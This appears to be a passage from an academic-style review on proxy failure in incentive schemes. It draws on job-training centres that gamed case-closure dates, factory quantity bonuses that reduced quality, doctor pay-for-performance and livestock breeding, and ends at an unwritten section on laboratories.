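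A centre usually had to reach a numerical standard to earn any award. For the employment rate, the Department started from a level that three-quarters of centres had exceeded in the previous two years, then adjusted it for local conditions. In one example, the standard fell from 62.4% to 56.6% for a centre with high local unemployment and many trainees on welfare. Georgia paid the full award for meeting the standard and nothing extra for exceeding it. Illinois paid more for better results, up to 40% above the standard, while New Jersey ranked its centres against one another. The incentive in a state like Georgia was therefore strongest near the cutoff, as it was under Chicago's probation rule for schools.

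### Choosing the day

Job training has no natural end. A trainee may take a course, fail to find work and come back for another, so officials let caseworkers decide when to close a case. Under the program that preceded JTPA, some centres kept cases open for two or three years after last seeing the trainee. In response, the Department required centres to close a case once the trainee had received no services for 90 days.

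The rule still gave a centre three months to choose when to close a trainee's case. If she had a job when her training ended, the centre did best to close the case at once, because about a quarter of trainees who were employed at closing were no longer in the same job three months later. If she had no job, the centre did best to wait and close the case on the day she found one, or on the 90th day if she still had not.

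In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) found this pattern in the records of the National JTPA Study. In a later review, *Measuring Government Performance* (2011), they report that the choice of day raised the employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%. Some of the people who account for the extra 11.3 percentage points did find work in the meantime, but the centres had not trained them any better.

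The end of the fiscal year offered a second opportunity. A centre typically arrived there with a stock of people who had finished training, had no job and were still within their 90 days. It could close their cases now or leave them for next year's figures. Suppose the standard is 60%, and the centre has already closed 100 cases and has 20 such people in stock. The best choice depends on how the year has gone:

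| Employed among the 100 closed cases | Best number of the 20 to close now | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | 62.5% |
| 63 | 5 | 60% |
| 55 | 20 | 46% |

The centre with 75 successes can close all 20 cases and keep its award. The one with 63 can close only five without losing it. The one with 55 has already lost the award, so it closes all 20 to avoid carrying any into the new year.

Real centres behaved in much this way. At the end of the year, a centre closed the cases of unemployed trainees sooner if it was far above or far below the standard than if it was in between. It is hard to think of a reason to do with training for this pattern, so it is strong evidence that the award drove the timing.

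Courty and Marschke also found evidence that the practice did harm beyond distorting the figures, which officials could correct for if they knew the size of the distortion. Centres that manipulated timing more raised their trainees' earnings less. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the fiscal year, and people who trained in June gained less. Courty and Marschke conclude that managing the timing took staff time away from training. The June results support this better than the comparison between centres, because a badly run centre might both train poorly and pursue awards, whereas the same centre is presumably about as well run in June as in March.

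### Why a good predictor can be a bad incentive

Officials choosing a measure would naturally look for one that correlates with the goal. Gibbons's example of accounting earnings has already shown that this is unsafe, and the multitask model shows exactly why. As with the teachers, let the goal be *y* = *f*·*a* + *ε* and the measure *p* = *g*·*a* + *φ*, where *a* is the list of efforts and *ε* and *φ* are luck. Before anyone rewards the measure, suppose all centres make the same routine effort. Then *f*·*a* and *g*·*a* are the same everywhere and contribute nothing to the differences between centres, so

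Cov(*y*, *p*) = Cov(*ε*, *φ*)

The correlation comes entirely from shared luck, such as a strong local economy that raises both earnings and the employment rate. It would be just as high if *f* and *g* pointed in opposite directions, so it gives no information about *f*·*g*, on which the measure's value as an incentive depends.

Once officials reward the measure, centres with different opportunities respond differently, and the covariance gains a second term:

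Cov(*y*, *p*) = Cov(*ε*, *φ*) + Cov(*f*·*a*, *g*·*a*)

This assumes that luck is unrelated to a centre's opportunities. The new term is positive if the centres that raise their scores most also contribute most to the goal, and negative if they contribute least.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Centres can put extra effort into training or timing. A unit of training adds 1 to both the goal and the measure. A unit of timing subtracts 1 from the goal, because it uses up staff hours. Timing adds 2 to the measure at half the centres and nothing at the other half, because the records there leave no room for it. Each effort costs half its square, as before. Luck adds variation to both the goal and the measure, with a variance of 4 in each and a covariance of 3, so the correlation between them is 0.75 without a reward.

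With a reward of *b*, every centre does *b* units of extra training, and centres that can profit from timing also do 2*b* units of timing. The goal and the measure both rise by *b* at centres that cannot profit from timing. At centres that can, the measure rises by 5*b* while the goal falls by *b*.

| Reward *b* | Average gain in measure | Average gain in goal | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
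| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | −5 | −0.40 |

Rewarding this measure makes centres work harder but achieves nothing on average, so the best reward is zero, even though an official who saw the correlation of 0.75 would think the measure excellent. At a reward of 2, the centres with the highest scores tend to do the least good.

This is closed proxy failure, derived from the model rather than assumed. The correlation falls as the reward rises because of what the centres can do, how much effort it takes them, and the fact that some can game the measure more easily than others.

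The last condition matters because if every centre could time equally well, all scores would rise by 5*b*, the goal would fall by *b* everywhere, and the correlation would stay at 0.75. A stable correlation therefore does not prove that a reward is doing good. The correlation would rise if centres differed only in how productive their training was, because a reward would widen real differences that appear in both the goal and the measure.

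### Looking for the drop

Because the correlation could move either way, its direction can be used to test for distortion. *A general test for distortions in performance measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008) compares the association between measure and goal before and after an organization starts to reward the measure. A drop indicates distortion. Unlike a search for suspicious dates or answer sheets, this test does not require researchers to know which trick the agents are using.

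They applied it to one of the main changes in the JTPA measures, when the Department began to reward employment three months after a case closed instead of on the day it closed. They found evidence consistent with distortion, which Sloof and van Praag (2014) describe as weak in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*. The evidence from the program that centres gamed the dates is therefore stronger than the evidence that rewarding a measure made it a worse guide to the goal.

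It is also hard to tell how much of the program's trouble was open failure, present from the start. Several researchers found that the early JTPA measures correlated poorly with the effect of training on earnings. But centres were already competing for awards on those measures. Employment on a single day may always have been a poor predictor of lasting earnings, or gaming may have made it one. Telling which would require data from before the awards began.

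Sloof and van Praag applied the same test to company executives. They studied American firms that began, mostly in the mid-1990s, to base executives' bonuses on Economic Value Added, which is roughly profit after tax minus a charge for the capital the firm uses. They treated shareholders' returns relative to those of other firms as the goal.

Firms choose their own bonus schemes, so a board may adopt a measure just when it happens to track the share price unusually well. The correlation would then probably fall afterwards even if no executive changed anything, because unusual luck tends not to last. Sloof and van Praag therefore compared the firms with similar ones that had not adopted the measure, using one comparison group to allow for general economic changes and another to allow for the boards' choice.

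Sloof and van Praag looked at the covariance as well as the correlation. In the example above, the covariance falls because timing harms the goal. If timing had no effect on the goal, the covariance would stay at 3, though the correlation at a reward of 1 would still fall to 0.53. A falling covariance is therefore a sign of actions that harm the goal, provided that incentives as a whole have not weakened. They conclude that the measure is distorted and that executives game it, but that it may still be better than the alternatives, since probably no measure a firm can use in practice is free of distortion.

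### Tricks that nobody listed

The Department of Labor had no list like the one in the example, which gives both actions and the effect of each on the measure. Its officials worked far from the centres, while managers and caseworkers learned every day which actions changed the figures.

One commentary on John and colleagues' article argues that this is normal. A regulator hires an agent because the agent is more skilled at the task, and the same skill makes the agent better at finding ways around the measure. The commentary gives the example of a salesperson who earns a commission of 10% on the first million dollars of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second and 20% on everything above that. If she closes $4 million of sales evenly over the year, she earns $400,000. If she closes them all in one quarter, she earns $650,000. The firm can fix this flaw, but she may then find another, and she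 will often be quicker than the firm. The commentary recommends hiring former agents as supervisors, bringing in outside experts, and giving agents a stake in the business, but warns that none of these reliably stops a determined agent.

The simplest of contract theorists' several replies is to pay at a constant rate. At a flat 10%, the salesperson earns $400,000 however she spreads her sales, so she has no reason to move them. In 1987 Holmström and Milgrom gave conditions under which such a linear contract is the best one for an agent who works over a period and can observe his progress. Under a scheme with a target, he adjusts his effort to his chances of reaching it, whereas under a constant rate an extra unit of output is always worth the same to him. They also argued for linear pay because it is robust. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) recount in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive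 provision* that James Mirrlees had shown in 1974 that a contract with only two wage levels could in theory come close to the first-best. But the principal needs very precise knowledge of the agent to set the cutoff, and small errors can make the contract perform badly.

Linear pay, a flat amount for each trainee with a job at closing, would have removed the incentive to move results from one year to the next, because a case would be worth the same in June as in July. Centres would still have had an incentive to inflate the total by waiting up to 90 days to close cases, since they would have earned money for every extra trainee who found work in that time.

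Carroll's 2015 result covers a principal who may not know everything the agent can do. Suppose she knows of one action, which produces 100 on average and costs the agent 25, and she offers him half the output. The known action pays him 50 on average, leaving him 25 after his costs, so he will take an unknown action only if it leaves him at least as much. Since no action has a negative cost, his pay must average at least 25. Output must then average at least 50, and the principal's half at least 25. Half is the best share for these numbers, and Carroll proved that no other kind of contract can guarantee her more, as long as the agent's pay can never be negative.

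The argument works because the agent can profit only by producing more of what the principal wants. If she paid him for a proxy instead, the same reasoning would guarantee her only a certain level of the proxy. A centre that finds a new way to choose its dates can meet such a guarantee without training anyone. Carroll's theorem therefore protects a principal who can observe her goal but does not know how the agent might reach it, whereas the Department could observe the measure but not the goal.

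### Hiding the criteria

A principal could also withhold exactly how the agent's performance will be measured. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service exams in 1830, arguing that candidates who do not know what will come up have to study everything. By contrast, the magazine *U.S. News* published the exact weights behind its ranking of American law schools. Some schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students, which raised their median test scores, and by creating jobs for their own graduates.

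Ederer and colleagues work out when secrecy is worthwhile. In their model an agent has two tasks, one of which he finds slightly easier, and only he knows which. The principal wants a balance of both. If she announces the pay rate for each task, he concentrates too much on the easier one. No announced linear rates can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks, even if she lets the agent pick from a menu. If she instead commits to tossing a coin after the work is done to decide which task earns the higher rate, an agent who dislikes risk will do some of each, because neglecting either could leave him badly paid.

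The coin toss makes the agent's pay more uncertain, and the principal has to compensate him for that. Ederer and colleagues prove that some open contract is always better if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if he dislikes risk too little to balance his work, or if the principal does not value balance enough. Secrecy is better, for example, when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when he strongly dislikes risk and the measures contain little noise. In the limit, it does as well as if the principal knew his preference. The coin toss only deters neglect of tasks that the principal has thought to include, and it does not deter tricks that raise both measures.

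Courty and Marschke suggested something similar for job training. Officials could check whether a trainee has a job on a random date within a long window, much as tax authorities choose returns to audit at random. A centre that did not know the date would have to help the trainee stay employed throughout the window. Keeping the date secret should also put less risk on centres than hiding the weights. If officials drew a separate date for each trainee, good and bad luck would largely cancel out across a centre's caseload, leaving the centre with little extra risk.

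### Officials who learn

Between 1988 and 1992 the Department replaced the measures taken at closing with follow-up measures of employment and earnings over the next three months, rather than adopting random dates. Investigators had reported that centres were favouring quick job placements over training that would last.

Courty and Marschke surveyed centres about the change in early 1994. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered the relevant questions said that caseworkers now kept track of people until the end of the three months. One centre telephoned its former trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and others offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances. Some caseworkers pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. Every administrator said that the centre had no further contact with trainees after that. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but it stopped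 as soon as the measurement did, which suggests that centres were still timing their efforts to the measurement date.

The Department also abolished a measure that rewarded low spending per trainee placed in a job, because officials believed it discouraged longer courses. According to the review in *Measuring Government Performance*, Marschke found in 2002 that this probably backfired. Centres moved people into vocational classes, which were the longest and most expensive of the main kinds of training and raised earnings the least. The cost measure had apparently served the goal better than anyone realized. Officials may also have been responding to firms that sold classroom training, which had lobbied against the measure.

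The Workforce Investment Act replaced JTPA in 2000. Officials measured most outcomes six months after training, surveyed trainees and employers about their satisfaction, and brought back a cost measure. They also compared each trainee's earnings before and after the program, which is closer to the goal than measuring only earnings afterwards. But this comparison can overstate the effect of training, because people tend to enrol when their earnings have just fallen, and those earnings would often have recovered without it.

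This back-and-forth resembles the proxy treadmill that John and colleagues describe in biology, and it violates the usual assumption that the principal knows how the agent will respond. Marschke and Courty's model in *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems* drops that assumption. Their principal learns whether a measure produces the right behaviour only by watching what agents do, and then she revises the scheme. She therefore has to try a measure out and cannot choose a good one by its past correlation with the goal. The model predicts that this correlation will change once she rewards the measure, which is the prediction the 2008 test examines.

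The model therefore describes how a principal discovers gaming, which the static multitask model cannot do. A full account of how a measure decays would also have to explain how agents learn to game it, since the centres were learning too. Whether a measure stays useful would then depend on whether officials or centres learn faster. Officials in this program were slow to respond. They kept the measures taken at closing from the early 1980s until around 1990, then left the follow-up measures that replaced them largely unchanged for another ten years.

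## Factory workers given a quantity bonus: experiments that measured quality in secret

Courty and Marschke could detect centres gaming their dates because the dates were on file. Neglect is harder to detect, because a researcher has to measure the work that a bonus might lead people to neglect, and people who know about the measurement have a reason to keep that work up. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, avoided this problem by hiring inspectors to measure quality without telling the workers.

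### Clocks, alarms and hidden inspectors

The experiment took place between 2009 and 2012 in five factories in Fujian, China. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks or fitting parts into clock modules. Managers counted each worker's output but checked the quality of at most 5% of it and did not record who had made the items they checked. The hired inspectors examined every item, away from the workshop or when the workers were off duty, and traced each defect to a worker and an hour.

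A session typically lasted three days. The first day was a baseline. On the second, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for that day only, and the other half received a letter that just thanked them for their hard work. On the third, the two groups swapped. In one clock factory, the bonus was 0.2 yuan for every unit above 700 in an hour, when the average worker had been making about 600. In one session, the bonus averaged 25 yuan, on top of a normal day's pay of 60 to 65. Nobody told the workers they were in an experiment.

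The bonus raised hourly output by about 16% compared with the thank-you letter. The inspectors calculated the defect rate as defects divided by all the mistakes a worker could have made. It averaged 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. Comparing each worker with herself, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% compared with the letter.

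The direction of that effect is more reliable than its size. In about a quarter of the hours, a worker made no mistakes. Because zero has no logarithm, Hong and colleagues added a tiny number to every defect rate before analysing percentage changes, which makes one defect instead of none count as an enormous increase. They report that a different tiny number would not change the conclusion and the raw rates give the same pattern.

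The factories may still have gained from the bonus, since output rose even after subtracting the defects, but that depends on how much a faulty clock costs them.

### Why existing piece rates matter

Three of the factories normally paid a flat hourly wage and two paid piece rates, meaning a sum for each unit. The bonus had very different effects in the two groups:

| Usual pay | Output with letter | Output with bonus | Defects at baseline | Defects with letter | Defects with bonus |
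|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | +21% | +50% | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Piece rate | +1% | +5% | 0.132% | 0.123% | 0.125% |

The changes in output are relative to baseline and are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases, so the 50% increase is closer to 65%. The rise in defects was statistically significant only for workers on a flat wage. For them, the letter alone raised output substantially but did not raise defects when each worker was compared with herself, so they could evidently produce somewhat more without making more mistakes. With the bonus they worked even faster and made more mistakes, either because they stopped taking care or because mistakes become more frequent at high speed.

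Hong and colleagues explain the difference with a version of the multitask model in which tasks compete. A worker puts effort *e*₁ into quantity and *e*₂ into quality and, like the teacher on a fixed wage, does some of each without an incentive. Only quantity earns her a reward, *b* per unit. If *C* is her cost of effort and subscripts mark its derivatives, she therefore chooses *C*₁ = *b* and *C*₂ = 0, which together imply

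d*e*₁/d*b* = *C*₂₂ / *D*

d*e*₂/d*b* = −*C*₁₂ / *D*

where *D* = *C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂². Both *C*₂₂ and *D* are positive because effort gets steadily more tiring, and *C*₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete. A higher reward for quantity therefore raises quantity and lowers quality, whatever the worker earned before.

The model predicts a smaller response from workers already on piece rates only if we also assume that going faster gets harder at an increasing rate. Suppose it takes a reward of *x* + *x*² per unit to get *x* extra units of quantity effort, and each extra unit displaces half a unit of care. A bonus of 6 then moves a worker on a flat wage from 0 to 2 and reduces her care by one unit. A worker who already earns a piece rate of 6 starts at 2. The same bonus raises her total reward to 12, which moves her only to 3 and reduces her care by half a unit. Without the *x*² term, the two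 workers would respond equally. The assumption is reasonable for manual work, since hands can only move so fast, but the basic model doesn't include it, so the difference is consistent with that model but not predicted by it.

The evidence for this explanation is also weaker than the evidence that the bonus reduced quality. Hong and colleagues assigned the bonus at random, but the factories had chosen their own pay systems. The two groups did different jobs, and the piece-rate workers made about 570 units an hour at baseline, compared with about 70 for the others. The piece-rate workers also reached the bonus target in only 31% of their bonus hours, compared with 87% for the others, and a worker who doubts that she can reach the target has little reason to speed up.

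The piece-rate workers hardly sped up, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether they would have sacrificed quality to do so. Their defect rate rose by an estimated 3.8% for each extra 1% of output, compared with 1.7% in the flat-wage group, but the 3.8% estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The model also implies that a piece rate should have made these workers less careful even before the experiment began, yet their baseline defect rate was about a fourteenth of the flat-wage group's. The two groups did different jobs, which may explain both the lower defect rate and the small response to the bonus.

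### When someone can see the quality

List, one of the economists behind the factory experiment, also worked on a study with the opposite result. Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, found that workers on a piece rate produced better work than workers on a fixed wage. They explain that workers often do not know how well an employer can detect poor quality. Paying by the piece would be a bad idea for an employer who could not detect it, so a worker may take the piece rate as a sign that this one can. The worker then takes more care, expecting poor work to have consequences even though the contract rewards only quantity.

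The workers in Fujian had less reason to draw that conclusion. They were regular employees who knew how lightly their factories inspected these jobs, and a one-day bonus did not suggest that this had changed.

Other studies that Hong and colleagues review also suggest that people protect work that others can see. In a 2012 paper, Hossain and List found no loss of quality when one of the same factories paid a quantity bonus for tasks where managers could observe quality. In another experiment, an economics journal paid its referees to meet a deadline. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, stayed as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who didn't know who they were, became slightly shorter.

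However, observing an agent's effort does not help much if the observation has no consequences. In a laboratory experiment at the University of Munich, reported in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2004), students played principals and agents, with a new anonymous partner in each of ten rounds. The agent chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks, and the principal earned ten times the product of the two, so an even split was much more valuable than an uneven one. The principal saw both efforts but could write a contract only on the first. She could offer either a piece rate for that task or a fixed wage with a promised bonus that she could not be forced to pay.

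Agents on piece rates chose an average effort of 8.95 on the paid task and 2.75 on the other. Agents who were promised a bonus put in about the same total effort but divided it almost evenly between the two tasks. Principals earned an average of 237 tokens when they promised a bonus and 67 when they paid piece rates.

The piece-rate results are roughly what the multitask model predicts, but the bonus results contradict its usual assumption that people care only about their own pay. A selfish principal would not pay the bonus, and an agent who expected this would do the minimum. The piece rate should then have been the better contract, yet principals offered the bonus 81% of the time.

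Fehr and Schmidt explain this by assuming that some people dislike unequal outcomes. Maximum effort costs the agent 150 tokens and produces 1,000 for the principal. If the fixed wage is 150, a fair-minded principal will pay a bonus of 425, which leaves each of them with 425. A selfish agent should therefore choose maximum effort if more than about 35% of principals are fair-minded, and the model assumes that 40% are. The model also implies that fair-minded agents are the ones who shirk, because they would resent an unpaid bonus too much to risk it. This is an odd result, and the experiment could not test it.

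### Bonuses for doctors

In 2002 the American health insurer PacifiCare announced bonuses for groups of doctors in California that reached targets on measures such as the share of women they screened for cervical cancer. The next year it joined five other insurers in a program that made the potential bonuses about ten times as large. *Can you get what you pay for?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) compared these groups with ones in the Pacific Northwest that also worked with PacifiCare but received no bonuses of this kind.

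Relative to the Northwest, cervical cancer screening rose by 3.5 percentage points in the first year of the larger program and by 6 in the second. No other rewarded measure improved consistently. Screening for chlamydia, which carried no bonus at first, fell by 2.5 points under PacifiCare's own program and by 5.3 in the first year of the larger one. Appropriate use of antibiotics, also unrewarded, seemed to fall by 2 to 4 points, but only five groups in the Northwest supplied data on it. Mullen and colleagues found neither a major improvement in care nor a notable disruption.

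In their model, a bonus can improve or worsen an unrewarded measure. If doctors respond by installing software that reminds patients of appointments, unrewarded screening may improve too. If they respond by spending less time on other work, that work will suffer. Mullen and colleagues expected chlamydia screening to rise because, like the rewarded screenings, it depends on calling patients in. When it fell, they suggested that even a small extension of a reminder system has a cost, which no bonus covered. They also cite a British study of a much larger program for general practitioners, in which rewarded and unrewarded care improved about equally.

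PacifiCare had published its quality measures since 1998, including ones that carried no bonus. If people protect visible work, publication should have limited the diversion of effort away from the measures without a bonus. The care most at risk would be care the insurer did not measure at all, which the study could not examine.

### Workers who care about the work

Doctors presumably want their patients to be well, and many factory workers take some pride in what they make. The multitask model handles this intrinsic motivation by treating some tasks as ones the agent partly values for their own sake. In the version used for teachers, where tasks do not compete, effort was *a* = *b g*. If the agent also gains *m*₁ and *m*₂ from each unit of effort on the two tasks, it becomes

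*a* = *b g* + *m*

An agent motivated only by pay would do nothing on an unpaid task, so a bonus for another task could not reduce that work. Agents with other motives do some unpaid work, and they do less of it when a task that pays a bonus competes for their effort. Hong and colleagues therefore assume that workers take some care unprompted, out of concern for the firm or to avoid boredom. Mullen and colleagues note that their predictions would hold even if doctors were altruistic, as long as the doctors value the benefits of care less than the insurer does.

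This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute. If quality falls after a quantity bonus, researchers can say that the tasks compete. If it stays the same, they can say that the tasks do not compete, or that the workers think someone is watching. If it rises, they can say that the tasks help each other, or that the bonus has changed what the workers believe. Each explanation may be correct, but choosing one after seeing the result does not test the theory, as with the unmeasured distortion of exams in India and Kenya. Researchers can test the theory only if they have evidence other than the result for which case applies, as when Hong and colleagues chose jobs with almost no individual quality control and then found that quality fell.

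Some predictions hold whatever the agent enjoys, provided that pay does not change his enjoyment. In the equations above, d*e*₁/d*b* is always positive, so a larger reward for one task alone can never reduce effort on that task. Mullen and colleagues cite experiments by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) which suggest that a small payment can sometimes be worse than none. Such a result contradicts the model unless payment weakens motivation, so that *m* depends on *b*. A modeller who allows that without specifying how strongly payment affects motivation can fit any response.

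The equations also imply a symmetry, because −*C*₁₂/*D* gives both the effect of a quantity reward on quality and the effect of a quality reward on quantity. If a small increase in the quantity reward lowers quality by half a unit, the same increase in the quality reward, from the same starting contract, should lower quantity by half a unit. This is a demanding test of the theory, because it doesn't require knowing how much the worker enjoys either task. But Hong and colleagues paid bonuses only for quantity, and Fehr and Schmidt allowed piece rates on only one task, so neither experiment can test the symmetry.

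According to the theory, principals should use weaker incentives when they cannot measure everything that matters. Some evidence on how firms pay also fits this prediction. Fehr and Schmidt cite a large 1990 study in which Charles Brown found that piece rates and similar incentives were less common in jobs with varied duties than in narrow ones. In 1999 MacLeod and Parent found that jobs paid by piece rate or commission tended to involve fewer tasks. These are correlations, and varied jobs differ from narrow ones in other ways, including how easily an employer can count any output at all.

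## Laying hens and research laboratories: selection in place of pay

The multitask model assumes an agent who weighs reward against effort. Teachers, caseworkers, factory workers and doctors can do this because they know about the reward, but a hen does not know that a breeder is counting her eggs, so it is not obvious that any of the model should apply to her. She lays what her body and her cage allow, and the breeder then decides whether she will have chicks. If the egg count diverges from what the breeder wants, the cause is that some hens leave more descendants than others, without any hen changing her behaviour to suit him.

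### Hens that share a cage

A breeder who wants more eggs from a henhouse might breed from the hens that lay the most. Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, explain that this can reduce the total number of eggs because the most productive hens in a shared cage are also the most aggressive, and they peck and cannibalize the others. A hen's own egg count leaves out the eggs that her cage-mates fail to lay because of her. If she causes each of eight cage-mates to lay 2 fewer eggs a year, her cage produces 6 fewer eggs overall, even though her own count is 10 above average.

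Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports an experiment, begun in 1982, that judged whole cages instead. Each cage held hens with the same father, and Muir kept or rejected each family as a unit. The results changed quickly:

| In shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
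| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. The number of laying days doubled, while the daily rate rose by less than a third.

For comparison, Muir kept an unselected line with one hen to a cage, where no cage-mate could hurt her. Its mortality was 9.1%, about the same as that of the selected hens in shared cages by the sixth generation. This comparison cannot show how much mortality in shared cages would have fallen without selection, for instance through better management, or what selection on individual egg counts would have done.

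*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment that compared the two kinds of selection in Japanese quail. Researchers selected two lines for body weight under restricted feeding, one using only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight and the other also using its effect on its companions. After 23 rounds of selection, the second line had gained about 0.5 grams per round. The first had gained nothing, and its mortality had risen. Its birds had better genes for their own growth, but their effect on each other had worsened enough to cancel the gain. Both the weight gain in the second line and the extra deaths in the first were only about twice their margins of error. Still, plants show a similar pattern. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, Goodnight found that leaf area in the small weed *Arabidopsis*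 responded to selection of groups but not of individuals.

### Faster growth and its side effects

Selection can also damage the animal that scores well. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviewed over 100 publications on meat poultry, pigs and dairy cows. Broilers, chickens raised for meat, had been reaching a given weight about one day sooner each year. In one comparison, 9.7% of a 1991 commercial strain died by 42 days of age, against 2.2% of a line descended from 1957 birds. A disorder of leg-bone growth affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the others. The two strains came from different populations, so selection for growth may not explain the whole gap.

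Turkeys provide a cleaner comparison because researchers had kept a randomly bred control line. In a natural outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas, 11.8% of the turkeys selected for weight died, compared with 1.6% of the controls. Commercial male turkeys had also grown so heavy that they injured the hens when mating. Breeders switched to artificial insemination, which let them keep selecting for weight.

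Breeders could select for heavier birds without knowing what would make them heavier, and part of the cause turned out to be appetite. When experimenters force-fed day-old chicks, those from a line selected for low weight could take 150% more than they ate voluntarily. Those from a high-weight line could take no more, apparently because they were already eating as much as their guts would hold. Rauw and colleagues call selection without knowledge of the physiology "essentially a black box technique". The Department of Labor had the same difficulty with its training centres, which raised the employment rate in ways that no official had listed.

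Whether this is proxy failure depends on what the breeders wanted. Growth rate was a good proxy if they wanted only cheap meat, but selecting for it made the animals less healthy, which was a proxy failure if they also cared about health.

### The breeder's equation and the agent's response

Biologists predict the effects of selection on several traits at once with the multivariate breeder's equation:

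Δ*z* = *G β*

Here Δ*z* is the change in the average of each trait from one generation to the next. The selection gradient *β* describes how strongly each trait, with the others held fixed, affects an animal's reproductive success. The diagonal entries of the matrix *G* are the heritable variances of the traits, and its other entries are their covariances, which are negative if the genes that raise one trait tend to lower another. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, credits the equation to Russell Lande and notes that it holds only under simplifying conditions.

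Suppose hens differ in egg number and in how well they and their cage-mates survive, with

*G* = [[1, −0.6], [−0.6, 1]]

The breeder selects on egg number alone, so *β* = (1, 0), and the equation gives Δ*z* = (1, −0.6). Egg number rises by 1 because the breeder selected for it. Survival falls by 0.6 because some genes affect both traits, even though the breeder did not select against it. If egg number has a weight of 1 and survival a weight of 2 in the breeder's goal, the proxy rises by 1 while the goal falls by 0.2 (1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2).

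Now consider an agent. The teacher's response was *a* = *b g* when both tasks were equally tiring and neither made the other harder. If his cost of effort is instead ½*a*ᵀ*Ca*, where the matrix *C* also records how the tasks compete, he chooses

*a* = *b C*⁻¹*g*

Give him a bonus of 1 on the first task alone, so that *b g* = (1, 0), and let *C* be the inverse of *G*, which is roughly [[1.56, 0.94], [0.94, 1.56]]. He then changes his efforts by (1, −0.6), exactly as the hens' traits changed. The positive 0.94 means that more work on one task makes the other more tiring, as it did for the factory workers in Fujian. The two formulas match term by term:

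| Selection | Reward |
|---|---|
| Change in average traits, Δ*z* | Change in effort, *a* |
| Selection gradient, *β* | Reward for each task, *b g* |
| Heritable variances and covariances, *G* | Inverse of the cost matrix, *C*⁻¹ |

This match is derived from two standard formulas with invented numbers, not from data on hens. But it shows that the pattern of distortion can arise without anyone calculating anything. The pattern depends on which changes are easy to make, either because they take little effort or because the population already contains the genes for them.

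The warning about correlations carries over too. Rauw and colleagues give the formula for the correlation a breeder can observe between two traits, *r*:

*r* = *h*₁*h*₂*r*_g + *e*₁*e*₂*r*_e

Here *r*_g is the genetic correlation, *r*_e is the environmental correlation, each *h*² is the heritable share of a trait's variance, and each *e*² is the rest. Suppose 36% of the variance in each trait is heritable, *r*_g is −0.6 as above, and *r*_e is 0.7 because a well-run henhouse improves both laying and survival. The observed correlation is then about +0.23. The breeder sees that good layers tend to survive, but selecting the best layers produces hens that die sooner. Officials who chose performance measures for job-training programs by their past correlation with earnings risked the same mistake.

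The entries of *G* also differ between populations. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites evidence that selection for egg production made hens more aggressive, but also a study in which hens that used feed efficiently were less aggressive than inefficient ones. A breeder therefore has to measure *G* in the flock being bred.

### What does not carry over

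The agent's formula gives a level of effort, whereas the breeder's equation gives a rate of change. If a school board keeps the same bonus for ten years, the teacher settles at (1, −0.6). If a breeder keeps the same selection for ten generations and *G* does not change, egg number rises by 10, survival falls by 6 and the goal falls by 2. The teacher stops because further effort would cost him more than it earned, but the breeder's equation has no term for such a cost. Selection stops changing the hens only when the useful genetic variation runs out or when birds with extreme traits fail to breed. Some long experiments, especially on mice, have reached such limits, but Rauw and colleagues found that commercial livestock had not.

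Selection also has no participation constraint. A teacher can resign, so the board has to count his fatigue as a cost. A broiler bred in a way that gives it bad legs cannot opt out, so its suffering affects the breeder's decision only if it reduces profit, if the breeder cares about it separately, or if the law requires him to consider it. It would therefore make no sense to calculate a surplus for hens by subtracting a "cost" with *G*⁻¹ in place of *C*, even though their response to selection has the same form as an agent's response to pay.

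In this account, hens do not choose their effort, and they have no foresight. A board that announces a bonus in September can change what teachers do in October, before it has paid anyone, but a new selection rule for hens changes nothing until the next generation hatches. It can act only on variants that already exist or later arise by mutation.

There is a best incentive strength only if someone can choose it, as a breeder can. In the example, selecting equally hard on survival alone would reduce egg number by 0.6 and raise survival by 1, for a gain of 1.4 in the goal. Dairy breeders made a similar change after fertility declined in high-yielding cows. According to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch source on agriculture, they began around 2000 to put less weight on milk and more on health and reproduction. They acted as principals by looking at the response and revising the reward.

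No breeder sets *β* in the wild. According to one commentary on John and colleagues' article, fitness is not a proxy for anything else, and natural selection does not play games, because it is not an intentional agent. Without a breeder, *β* only describes which animals leave more young, and asking whether it is set too high has no meaning until someone names a goal and a party that could pursue it.

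### Laboratories judged by their publications

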